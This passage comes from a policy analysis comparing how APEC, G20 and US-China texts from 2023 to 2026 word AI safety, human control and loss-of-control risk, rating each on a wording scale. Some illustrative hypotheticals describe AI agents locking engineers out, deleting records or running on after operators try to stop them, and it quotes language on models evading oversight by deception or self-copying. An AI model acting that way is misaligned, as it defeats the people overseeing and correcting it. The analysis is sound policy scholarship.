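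*US, China pitch AI action plans at APEC events* (Yoo, 2025) reports that a Chinese official promoted multilateral cooperation at the same event, and calls the US and Chinese strategies "sharply contrasting". They differed on who should lead and whether countries should write rules together. South Korea presented itself as the mediator.

The final text included something for each side. Its passages on private investment and infrastructure suit a government that wants to sell data centres and chips, while those on training, unequal access and cooperation between economies fit China's campaign at the United Nations to help countries build their AI capacity. The leaders avoided taking a position on common rules by "acknowledging member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies". They named no outside body that might write such rules, neither the United Nations nor the World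 AI Cooperation Organization that Xi proposed at the same summit.

The clause on different approaches probably made it much easier for both governments to agree, since a government could sign whether it favoured licensing powerful models or leaving them unregulated. But such a clause works only for subjects on which members can adopt different policies, such as training programmes for civil servants, and not for risks that cross borders.

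APEC's view of its own role may also have helped keep the text focused on economics. According to a chair's statement from APEC (2025), some delegations at Incheon spoke about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and others answered that APEC was not a forum for resolving "geopolitical and security issues". A member could object to a sentence on dangerous AI systems on the same grounds, though the published record does not show anyone doing so. The objection would be less convincing in that case, because a failure of widely used AI systems would also be an economic problem.

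The emphasis on using AI continued when China took over as host. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports on a forum that APEC's digital economy group held in Chengdu in July 2026. Participants said the next challenge was to turn AI into practical benefits, rather than to build more powerful models. Kratsios had told APEC much the same a year earlier. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, opened the forum by calling for AI development that was open, people-centred and "safe", the last of which the leaders had left out in Gyeongju.

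## Shenzhen 2026: what APEC leaders agreed on AI with China as host

For much of its year as APEC host, China planned to give the leaders a text on AI. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, they adopted the Shenzhen Outlook and a shorter statement on technology and jobs. Both texts mostly use "digital and emerging technologies" where one would expect "AI". The leaders also named some harms, which they had not done at Gyeongju, so the Outlook is at level 2 on the wording scale. No earlier G20 or APEC leaders' text approved by a Trump administration was above level 0.

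### The Chengdu statements of July

APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July and adopted a statement subtitled "Digital Technologies and AI for the Empowerment of an Asia-Pacific Community" (APEC, 2026). Li Lecheng, the Chinese industry minister who chaired the meeting, said it had stressed faster development of communication and computing infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026).

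Most of the statement is about access and growth. The ministers encouraged the use of AI in factories, farming and public services, and wanted small firms to have affordable AI tools in regional languages, according to CADE Project's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI*. The statement also covers level 2 subjects. The ministers agreed to work with companies and civil society on data breaches, online fraud, privacy and children's online safety, and encouraged technology companies to be more accountable.

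The ministers came closest to addressing the safety of AI systems themselves when they supported open-source AI with suitable security safeguards. Anyone can download and change an open-source model, and its developer cannot take the copies back. The developer therefore has to put safeguards in place, and test whether the model resists control, before releasing it. But the ministers may have meant only safeguards against hackers.

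A day later, ministers, officials, business leaders and researchers met in the same city for a High-Level Forum on AI. They issued their own statement, which APEC (2026) summarises in four priorities: "promoting the secure development and deployment of AI", responsible adoption, good conditions for innovation, and broad cooperation. The word "development" is useful because it covers the time before anyone uses a system, which the G20 ministers left out at Chapel Hill that September. APEC also reported that participants asked AI developers for more transparency and governments for "interoperable governance approaches", meaning rules that can differ but still work together.

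The forum's statement uses "secure", but the English account of Zhuang Rongwen's opening speech has "safe". He may well have used the word that the statement's Chinese drafters had in mind, 安全 (*ānquán*), which means both. The Chinese version of the Outlook on 中国网, for example, uses 安全 for both "safe and resilient transport links" and "secure innovation ecosystem". A Chinese negotiator who accepts "secure" in an English text on AI might therefore think it covers safety as well, though readers of the English would have less reason to think so.

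### China's plan for a leaders' text on AI

China's plan initially focused on growth. In May its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked APEC's senior officials for a "roadmap for innovation-driven growth" through AI and the digital economy, APEC reported. In Dalian on 27 August, he said China would circulate the "zero draft" of a "Shenzhen Declaration" in late September (Ma, 2026, *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu at the Opening Session*). He also wanted a separate statement on a free trade area for the Asia-Pacific, an outcome on connectivity, and "outcome documents on AI and the digital economy". The AI documents were meant to "seize the opportunities" of the technology, and he mentioned no risks from it.

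APEC's Business Advisory Council, through which companies advise the forum, similarly called for responsible and "innovation-friendly" approaches to AI that would help small firms and developing economies take part, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026).

By November the plan included safety. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) summarises APEC's 16 November description of a statement that China had proposed. The proposed text encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for "safe and trusted development" and action on digital divides. If the leaders had adopted all of this, their text would probably have been at level 3. The description doesn't mention frontier AI or loss of control, so even China's proposal seems to have fallen short of level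 4.

Stan (2026) notes in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that Chen, the officials' chair, gave no details when he announced the "important consensus" on AI the next day. The headline goes further than Chen's quoted words. According to AsiaOne, he said that members had held "in-depth discussions" on subjects including "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI", which does not mean they agreed on them.

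On 17 November, Carlos Kuriyama, who directs APEC's policy support unit, said that the leaders' text was not final either and that the Americans were working with the other delegations on shared wording, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026). The day before, the United States had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad. Kuriyama did not expect the new tensions to derail the statement. The leaders did reach agreement two days after he spoke, but the texts they adopted did not ask for AI to be safe or trusted.

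### The risks in the Outlook

The sentence on risk is in paragraph 12 of the Outlook. In the English copy from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, the leaders "encourage economies to address potential risks", such as data breaches, online scams, and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The aim is to "strengthen and enhance the digital environment".

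This sentence does not mention AI, so a strict reader could put the Outlook at level 0. Level 2 is fairer because in the next paragraph the leaders commend APEC's discussions on "digital and emerging technologies including the APEC AI Initiative". They evidently counted AI among these technologies. Leaders used similarly broad wording on risk in Rome in 2021 and San Francisco in 2023, but did not indicate that they meant to include AI.

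Two of the three examples, data breaches and online scams, had appeared in the Chengdu ministers' statement. The leaders left out the ministers' points about children and the accountability of technology companies. The ministers had agreed to work together on these harms, whereas the leaders only encouraged each economy to deal with them.

The third example covers only "deliberate" misuse. If a thief uses an AI agent to break into a clinic's computers and copy its patients' records, the leaders' sentence covers this as both a data breach and deliberate misuse. If the clinic's own agent deletes the records while clearing disk space, neither example applies, because nobody has misused anything and no data has leaked. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a health ministry could still treat the accident as one of the "potential risks", but the leaders gave it no particular reason to.

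The Outlook does not mention human oversight. The nearest phrases, "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches" in paragraph 13, do not count as oversight. The "secure innovation ecosystem" in paragraph 11 resembles the "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems" of Gyeongju, which were at level 0.

In one respect the leaders were more cautious at Gyeongju, where the second paragraph of the APEC declaration mentions the "profound and long-term implications" of AI. The second paragraph of the Outlook describes "technological breakthroughs" as "contributing to the economic growth, resilience, and dynamism of our region". The sentence before it mentions "complex challenges", but these are challenges of a changing world, not of technology.

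### Where the Chinese version names AI

The Chinese version of the Outlook mentions AI three times. In one, the leaders warn of the deliberate misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies" (人工智能和其他新兴技术), where the English has "digital and emerging technologies". Another is in the title of the AI Initiative, which also appears in the English. The third is in a list of the year's ministers' meetings, which includes the "digital and AI" meeting in Chengdu.

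The leaders only "note" that the meetings in that list took place, whereas they "appreciate" the results of a different meeting, of foreign and trade ministers, and call them a basis for future work. They did not endorse what the ministers agreed in Chengdu, so the Chengdu statement gained little authority from them.

The Chinese version may mention AI in the sentence on misuse because Xinhua's translators worked from an earlier English draft that still had "AI and other emerging technologies" and missed a late change. Or the Chinese hosts may have restored the word for readers at home, where nobody could object to it. The first explanation seems more likely, because a host that wanted to put AI back into the text would probably have done so in more than one sentence. In either case, the leaders' negotiators agreed on the English version.

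### A statement on jobs that probably began as one on AI

On the same day, the leaders adopted the Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity, although the text came out only on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The statement mentions AI once, in the title of the AI Initiative. The same is true of the Chinese version from APEC (2026), whose title refers to "emerging technologies" but not "digital" ones.

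The jobs statement was very probably about AI at an earlier stage. Ma had promised outcomes on trade, connectivity and innovation, and had placed AI under innovation. The leaders adopted one document on each subject, and the jobs statement is the one on innovation. Its wording also has traces of an earlier version. The table compares what officials and leaders had written or said about AI with the closest passages in the two Shenzhen texts.

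| Earlier wording about AI | Wording adopted in Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| "Support workers to navigate the AI transition" (AI Initiative, 2025) | "Supporting people and businesses in navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| AI literacy programmes (Chengdu ministers) | "Digital and emerging technologies literacy" |
| AI in health care, education and energy (China's proposal) | The use of "digital and emerging technologies" in the same three fields, and in others |
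| The role of data in driving the growth of AI (Chen Xu) | "The vital role of data in powering digital transformation" |
| "Safe and trusted development" (China's proposal) | No wording |

Of these, "digital and emerging technologies literacy" most strongly suggests that someone replaced "AI" throughout a draft. Schools teach digital literacy, and many now teach AI literacy, but it is hard to imagine a course in emerging technologies as such, which would also have to cover gene editing and new batteries. In the Outlook, the leaders also support a reliable and affordable power supply for the development of "digital and emerging technologies", although AI is the technology whose demand for electricity worries governments.

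It is also possible that China's AI text was a separate document, which members dropped while keeping an existing statement on jobs. But the jobs statement covers the same sectors as the proposal APEC described three days earlier, so if there were two drafts, they had a lot in common.

The remaining text is at level 0. Although the statement is about employment, the leaders named no harm from AI or any other technology, including job loss. They referred to "labor market transformation and needs" and proposed training in response. The firmest sentence in the English copy on the website of the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone is "We will protect the rights of workers", but the leaders did not say which rights are in danger. In the G20's Rio de Janeiro declaration, by contrast, leaders acknowledged risks to workers from AI. The word "safety" occurs once in the APEC statement, in "occupational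 safety and health", which the leaders want technology to improve.

The follow-up arrangements also suit a text on jobs. APEC's working group on human resources, which knows about training and labour markets, is responsible for the work and will report through the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation. The group would be poorly suited to judging whether companies were developing AI safely.

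### Who might have wanted "AI" removed

No published account shows who, if anyone, asked for the change. The United States is the obvious candidate, because its officials had spoken against global governance of AI at Incheon and Chapel Hill. A statement on safe AI, proposed by China and adopted in Shenzhen, would also have made China look like the leader on the subject. If this was the American concern, the objection was to the document rather than the term "AI", which the Trump administration had accepted in seven paragraphs of the Gyeongju Declaration and used throughout the Chapel Hill statement.

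It is still unclear why negotiators removed "AI" even from harmless sentences about health care and electricity, since they could have weakened the safety wording and still named the technology. In the English text, the term remains in the name of the AI Initiative, which they could not change.

A disagreement over terms would explain this pattern better. The Trump administration has begun to call AI "super intelligence". Other members may have been unwilling to adopt that phrase, and "digital and emerging technologies" would have let everyone avoid choosing between the two terms. This is a guess, and the American preference for "super intelligence" would have to be recent, since the Americans accepted "AI" at Chapel Hill in September.

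China also had difficulties as host on trade. In August it wanted a separate statement on the free trade area, but the Outlook gives the area one paragraph, which says economic integration should proceed "in a manner that is market-driven". The trade document that the leaders welcomed in the Outlook is a framework for digitalising trade. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026), the Outlook does not mention the World Trade Organization, the multilateral trading system or rare earths, the metals whose export China controls. Only the connectivity document stayed close to the plan. Singh concluded that China had hosted well "without emerging as APEC’s undisputed visionary leader", which fits both the trade and the AI texts. The safety wording may have suffered from a general reluctance to give the host what it wanted.

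### From "Declaration" to "Outlook"

The title of the main text changed late. Ma called it the "Shenzhen Declaration" in August, and five days before the leaders met, China's foreign ministry was still seeking agreement on a declaration, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). After the adoption, Xinhua first reported that the leaders had approved a "declaration" that put forward a "Shenzhen Outlook" for the region, but in the published text, "Outlook" is the title of the whole document.

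Officials gave no reason for this, Lianhe Zaobao reported. The newspaper also cited a Nikkei report that APEC's website briefly listed the Outlook among the leaders' declarations and then took it down. It had not returned by ten that evening. APEC has since put it back under the title "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration".

The timing suggests that a member objected to the word "declaration", perhaps preferring "outlook" because it sounds more like a forecast than a commitment. If China had only wanted a more distinctive name, it would probably have used it earlier. The change has little practical effect. The text opens with "We, the Economic Leaders of APEC", like its predecessors, and has the same numbered paragraphs and the same verbs. The leaders' use of "encourage" for action on AI risks matters more than the document's name.

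### What Xi and Trump told the meeting

Xi Jinping chaired the leaders' meeting and used his address mainly to argue for cooperation. APEC (2026) headlined its account "Asia-Pacific Cooperation Must Not Turn Backward". Lianhe Zaobao reported that Xi compared the members to people in one boat on a rough Pacific and named trade, connectivity, innovation and development as the four pillars of an Asia-Pacific community.

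Trump told the other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). His remark about "bad elements" is compatible with the Outlook's sentence on risk, and might have allowed a stronger one, since the phrase could include a system that misbehaves as well as a person who misuses it. His opposition to regulation excludes common rules, but not a call for AI to be safe. Companies can test their models for dangerous behaviour without being required to, and the leaders could have encouraged this in the same voluntary language they used for everything else.

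The Outlook does no more than Gyeongju did to settle who should make rules for AI. The leaders mentioned neither the United Nations nor the World AI Cooperation Organization that Xi had proposed a year earlier, and they gave no new body a role. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in separate talks in Shenzhen. APEC's digital ministers are due to take up the Chengdu commitments again in Vietnam in 2027, where they could return to the points on children, company accountability and open-source models that their leaders did not adopt.

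## Stronger wording that both governments accepted elsewhere

In November 2023, the United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments agreed to it at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Two weeks later, APEC leaders met in San Francisco and adopted a declaration that does not mention AI. The United States and China have since accepted wording on safety and human control at the United Nations and in talks with each other, but none of it is as strong as the Bletchley warning.

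### Bletchley: control and human intent

The UK government published the official text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* in 2023. In its fourth paragraph, the governments wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. They attributed these risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. They also saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

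The paragraph reaches level 4 on the wording scale in two ways. The governments singled out the most capable models as a source of danger and named unintended problems of control. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online, and the agent locks the engineers out because their updates take the site down for a minute. The Bletchley wording covers this case, but the G20 and APEC wording on fraud and malicious use would not, because nobody has misused the agent.

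"Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", but here it probably means something more serious than a chatbot ignoring its instructions, because the governments mention catastrophic harm three sentences later. They explained that they were worried because the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

The commitments are weaker than the description of the risks. The governments said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to "prevent misuse and issues of control". They promised to identify risks together, build a shared body of evidence and write risk-based policies, but set no limits on what companies may build. They also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". APEC leaders included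 a similar clause in their AI Initiative at Gyeongju, which named no risk from AI, so such a clause can appear in a text at either level 0 or level 4.

Much of the rest of the Bletchley text comes from the G20. Its third paragraph repeats, in the same order, the list from the G20's New Delhi declaration of two months earlier, with "appropriate human oversight" between safety and ethics. The only real change is that "biases" became "bias mitigation". The negotiators also kept most of the G20's sentence on a "pro-innovation" approach that takes risks into account. They therefore started from agreed language and added the paragraph on frontier AI. A year later, the G20 leaders in Rio de Janeiro repeated the list but not the paragraph on frontier AI.

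The declaration lists the countries represented but has no signatures. The UK government (2023) still announced it as an agreement that included the United States and China. The list has 28 countries and the European Union. It includes 15 of the G20's 19 countries (all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa) but only 10 of APEC's 21 members. New Zealand, also in APEC, joined in October 2024.

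Both governments agreed on the danger, but only the United States joined the first plan for testing the models. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed working together on safety tests. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists the United States but not China.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, so no government had to declare its support. According to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024), China still did so by co-sponsoring the text, as did 122 other countries. A government has to ask to be listed as a co-sponsor.

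The resolution is at level 3. Member states resolved to promote safe AI systems and included human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions. The resolution does not cover military AI or AI systems that evade their overseers. The American representative used blunter language when she introduced it, referring to the "many existential challenges posed by artificial intelligence", according to the United Nations' summary of the meeting.

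China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. It mainly concerns poorer countries' access to AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that both resolutions warned of AI's dangers, so the Chinese one is at least level 1. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his government also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI.

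### The AI summit in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, part of the series that began as the AI Safety Summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the event as a "decisive shift" away from "theoretical hazards" and towards spreading AI's benefits. The summit's New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact is separate from the G20's 2023 New Delhi declaration.

Fortune (2026) reports that both the United States and China endorsed the text, which came out a day later than most people had expected. The first count of signatories was 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia later gave a total of 91. ThePrint listed Russia, which was not at Bletchley, among the signatories.

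More governments accepted this text than accepted the Bletchley Declaration, but its wording on safety is much weaker. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" "foundational to building trust" and to maximising benefits. The sentence mentions no danger, and it is at level 0 by the standard applied to "secure, accessible and reliable" at Gyeongju. "Robust" is a somewhat better reason for level 3 than "reliable" was, because engineers use it for systems that keep working properly under unusual conditions, but a robust system, like a reliable one, can still be unsafe.

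### What Biden and Xi agreed

After two leaders meet, each government usually writes its own summary, called a readout, which the other side does not have to approve. A phrase is good evidence of agreement only if both readouts include it or both governments release the same text.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, in the week of the APEC summit. According to the White House readout, the leaders affirmed the need to address the "risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety through government talks. This wording would be level 4 because it singles out advanced systems. The Chinese readout lists the talks among several areas of cooperation and omits the warning about risks. The two governments agreed to talk, but the readouts do not show that they agreed on what the danger was. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement.

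The two governments accepted firmer wording a year later in Lima. Both readouts of their meeting on 16 November 2024 include the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", and to address AI's risks and improve its safety. APEC leaders finished their own meeting there the same day with a declaration that mentioned only AI's benefits.

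The nuclear sentence is at level 3. It is stricter than "appropriate human oversight" in that it names a decision people must always make themselves, but it sets no limit on how much they may rely on AI in doing so. A president with eight minutes to respond to a computer's warning of incoming missiles would still make the decision, but might have no way to check the warning.

### The "super intelligence" dialogue of September 2026

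The US-China talks on AI lapsed when Trump returned to office. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (July 2026) described the coming round as the first under his administration. The round was meant to cover the risks of frontier models. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May.

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of results. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same two items. Both governments expected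 the next round of the dialogue by November.

Only the term for the technology differs. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Xinhua kept "AI" throughout. This makes it more plausible that negotiators at Shenzhen wrote "digital and emerging technologies" to avoid choosing between the two terms.

The American text is at level 1 because the leaders named only unspecified risks. Taken literally, "super intelligence" would put it at level 4, but the White House uses the term for AI in general. The incident channel matters more than that level suggests, because it gives the two governments a way to warn each other, which no G20 or APEC text does. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's servers by mistake, officials in Washington would know whom to call, though it is unclear whether they would have to. Berkowitz (2026)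 points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

Xi wanted stronger wording than this. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that "AI must be kept under human control". Two days later, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang's account of the agreement does not include human control. Probably either Trump did not accept Xi's sentence or Xi did not press for it. The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)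 describes Trump as resisting curbs on AI at the same summit.

### Shenzhen: spoken accounts and written texts

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day APEC leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. Accounts of what the two men agreed on AI differ considerably.

In China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". "Always remains" implies that people could lose control, so the phrase is close to level 4, but Xinhua attributes it only to Xi. Xinhua writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but does not use those words about AI. The remarks it attributes to Trump do not mention AI.

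The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers a single drone that picks its own target, but the second probably does not.

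"Involved" is also a weak requirement. An officer who sends out a hundred drones in the morning is involved in whatever they attack that afternoon. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the same caution applies because China's readout doesn't mention them.

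Xi and Bessent may have been describing the same part of the conversation, since both spoke of people staying in charge. But Xi was talking about all AI, and Bessent about the armed forces. The common ground between their accounts is narrower than either account, and no more specific than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

The two presidents did approve a written text that day, together with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua published it in full as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House released it as the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and it does not mention AI. The point on nuclear war would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but the presidents instead reaffirmed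 the Cold War formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

### Texts that one or both governments stayed out of

The most detailed wording on control risk in any of these texts is in the ministers' statement from the second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The United States signed it, but China did not, although it had sent a delegation to the ministers' session. The signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This is a much more concrete description of loss of control than "issues of control", the phrase used six months earlier.

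At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined about 60 countries in a statement calling for AI that is, among other things, "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US refusal is weak evidence of its position on safety, because the statement was also about inclusive and sustainable AI, terms that the Trump administration dislikes. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

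Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). American officials had agreed to a channel with China for such alerts six weeks earlier.

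All the level 4 wording in the table below dates from 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president. The main evidence that the Trump administration would accept wording on human control is one television interview.

| Text or meeting | Date | United States | China | Wording level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Agreed | Agreed | 4 |
| Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | November 2023 | Own readout | Own readout | 4 in the American readout only |
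| UN resolution led by the United States | March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored | 3 |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | 4 |
| UN resolution led by China | July 2024 | Supported | Proposed | At least 1 |
| Biden and Xi, Lima | November 2024 | In its readout | In its readout | 3 |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | 3 |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | 0, or 3 if "robust" counts as safety |
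| Trump and Xi, Washington | September 2026 | In its list of results | In its list of results | 1 |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 3 |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Xi's words in China's readout | No joint text on AI |
| Declaration with Russia, Shenzhen | November 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | AI not mentioned |

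## Why the two forums have left out loss of control

G20 and APEC leaders have adopted six declarations since the Bletchley summit, at San Francisco, Lima, Rio de Janeiro, Gyeongju, Johannesburg and Shenzhen, and none of them mentions the risk of losing control of AI. No government has publicly explained the omission, so any explanation has to rely on what officials have said about the two forums or about AI in general, and on what the leaders were willing to write about other subjects.

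A full explanation would have to cover all six texts and account for the Bletchley Declaration, in which most G20 governments accepted a warning that they have not repeated in the G20.

### Economic forums run by economic officials

The simplest explanation is that loss of control is outside the forums' mandate. In the New Delhi declaration, G20 leaders called their group "the premier forum for international economic cooperation" and recognised that it "is not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues". At Shenzhen, APEC leaders similarly described their forum as the region's premier platform for economic cooperation, according to the Chinese version on 中国网. Kratsios relied on the same idea at Incheon in 2025, when he told ministers that APEC existed to support economic growth and that the age of AI "does not change that".

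The American G20 presidency has read the mandate narrowly. The State Department promised to return the forum to "its core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity", in an announcement quoted in Global Summitry Project's *Something of a Contradiction*. According to Stimson Center's *G20 2026*, this means putting most of the work in the finance track, under the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, told the news agency TASS in November 2026 that the Miami draft focused on key economic problems.

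However, G20 leaders have often gone beyond economics. In the New Delhi declaration, their sentence about security issues continues with the exception that such issues "can have significant consequences for the global economy", and it comes in the middle of a long passage on the war in Ukraine. Just before it, the leaders called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Later in the declaration, they condemned terrorism and expressed concern about the trafficking of small arms.

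The war got into the declaration partly because it had raised food and energy prices. Loss of control could get in the same way. If an AI agent handling payments for several large banks kept running after its operators tried to stop it, finance ministers would discuss it the same day.

The mandate explanation works better for APEC. At Shenzhen its leaders wrote about corruption, illegal logging, illegal fishing and marine litter, all of which affect trade or natural resources, but they did not write about war or weapons. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a separate declaration on nuclear war that day.

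The mandate probably matters most because it means that finance, trade and digital ministries prepare the texts. The G20 deals with technical dangers in detail when one of its expert bodies is responsible for them. In New Delhi, for example, the leaders welcomed the Financial Stability Board's work on a common format for reporting cyber incidents at financial institutions and asked it for an action plan with timelines. A common format for reporting AI incidents would be a similar project, but no G20 body has the job of proposing one. So the mandate makes loss of control harder to include, but doesn't rule it out.

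### Members who want access to AI first

Both forums need the consent of every member, and many members worry more about being left behind in AI than about losing control of it. When the UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to a United Nations transcript. Sierra Leone's foreign minister warned that the gap between rich and poor countries could widen. Neither country is itself a G20 member, but both belong to the African Union, which is.

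These concerns help to explain why so much of what the G20 added on AI in Rio and Johannesburg is about access. They do less to explain why loss of control is missing, because a government can want both access and control. In the same speeches, Algeria asked for a human to make every decision to use lethal force, and Sierra Leone wanted people to keep control of military AI. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are among the members one would expect to put development first, yet all four accepted the Bletchley wording.

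Members that were not at Bletchley could still have objected. Russia and Mexico are the only governments that belong to both forums but are not on the Bletchley list, so either could have blocked the wording in all six texts. Russia seems more likely to have done so, since it has been at odds with the British hosts and their allies over Ukraine and might not have wanted to adopt language from their summit. There is no evidence that it objected, though, and it joined the consensus on the UN's 2024 resolution on safe AI.

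The need for consensus also doesn't always make negotiators drop a disputed subject. On Ukraine, the G20 leaders in New Delhi wrote that there were "different views and assessments of the situation", which let them mention the war without agreeing about it. None of the leaders' passages on AI records a similar dispute over risk. The closest is the Gyeongju clause on "different approaches" to AI policy, which concerns how governments respond to AI rather than the risks it poses.

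This suggests that nobody pushed hard for wording about loss of control. The hosts had the best opportunity, because they normally write the first draft. The United States, Peru, Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and China have each hosted a summit since the Bletchley summit, and none is known to have proposed such wording to the other leaders. The American omission is the most surprising, because Biden's officials had just accepted such wording at Bletchley.

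### The habit of reusing old wording

The G20's agreed language on AI dates from 2019 and does not mention loss of control. Leaders have kept reaffirming it, and have repeated almost unchanged their 2023 list of issues to address. Drafters who start from the previous year's paragraph and make small improvements are unlikely to add a new category of risk.

This explanation fits the Johannesburg declaration best, because South Africa needed a text that would pass quickly. It also fits the San Francisco declaration fairly well, because the APEC negotiators seem to have adapted a G20 sentence.

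But the habit has never stopped negotiators from adding things they wanted. Human oversight first appeared in the leaders' text in New Delhi, and generative AI in Rio. The Bletchley negotiators had borrowed the G20's list, and G20 diplomats could likewise have proposed the Bletchley paragraph on frontier AI, which most, though not all, G20 members had already approved.

Reuse of earlier wording explains even less about Gyeongju and Shenzhen, because negotiators there edited the texts closely, removing "safety" from one and probably "AI" from another.

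### American opposition to global governance

The Trump administration has stated its position on international AI governance more plainly than any other government. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed the G20 among the bodies that had proposed rules or strategies for AI, and complained that too many such efforts "advocated for burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct (CNAS 2025, a copy of the plan with staff comments). That September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

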